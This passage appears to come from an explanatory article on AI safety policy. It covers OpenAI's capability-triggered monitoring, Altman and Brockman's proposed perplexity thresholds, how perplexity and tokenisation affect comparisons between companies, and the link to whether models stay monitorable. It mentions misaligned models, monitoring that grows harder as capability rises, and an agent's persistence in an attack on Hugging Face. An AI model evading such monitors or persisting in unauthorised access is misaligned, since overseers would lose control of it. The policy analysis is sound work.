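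This differs from the 2025 approach because general capability triggers the monitoring, so nobody has to explain how a particular test could lead to a disaster before OpenAI watches it. In 2025 Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI required safeguards against misaligned models only in the cyber category, and the new rule partly addresses that complaint. Staff still need some idea of harm to decide what the monitors should look for, but "unauthorised access" covers far more cases than a scenario with one attacker and one target. The high cost of monitoring is also a reason a company might want a threat model, so that it can monitor only the activities that need it.

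### A general score as a shared limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on a series of capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other evaluations, and that no company pass one without showing that it has sufficient safeguards.

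Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its perplexity is one divided by the average (geometric mean) probability it gave to the pieces that actually came next. If that average is a quarter, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given equal probability to four options each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

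A perplexity score doesn't refer to any attacker, victim or harm, so it is even further from a threat model than METR's time horizon. Pachocki acknowledged that it is also hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report relaying a TechCrunch article. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

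Comparison is hard partly because companies divide text differently. Suppose one company's model treats "waterworks" as a single piece and gives it a probability of one in 16, for a perplexity of 16. Another company's model splits the word into "water" and "works" and gives each piece a probability of one in four. Its perplexity is 4, although it was no better at predicting the whole word. Companies could correct for this by measuring predictions per letter on the same text, but they would have to keep that text out of their training data.

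Altman and Brockman suggest that the criteria for going beyond the first perplexity threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found monitoring harder as models become more capable. A company would have to make its case when its model reached a threshold on this general score, and the case would have to address a specific worry about control. A rule like this could work before anyone agrees on how a very capable system would do harm.

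It could also miss a change that hardly affects the score, such as the persistence that mattered so much in the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that keeps trying may be no better at predicting the next word than one that stops after an hour.
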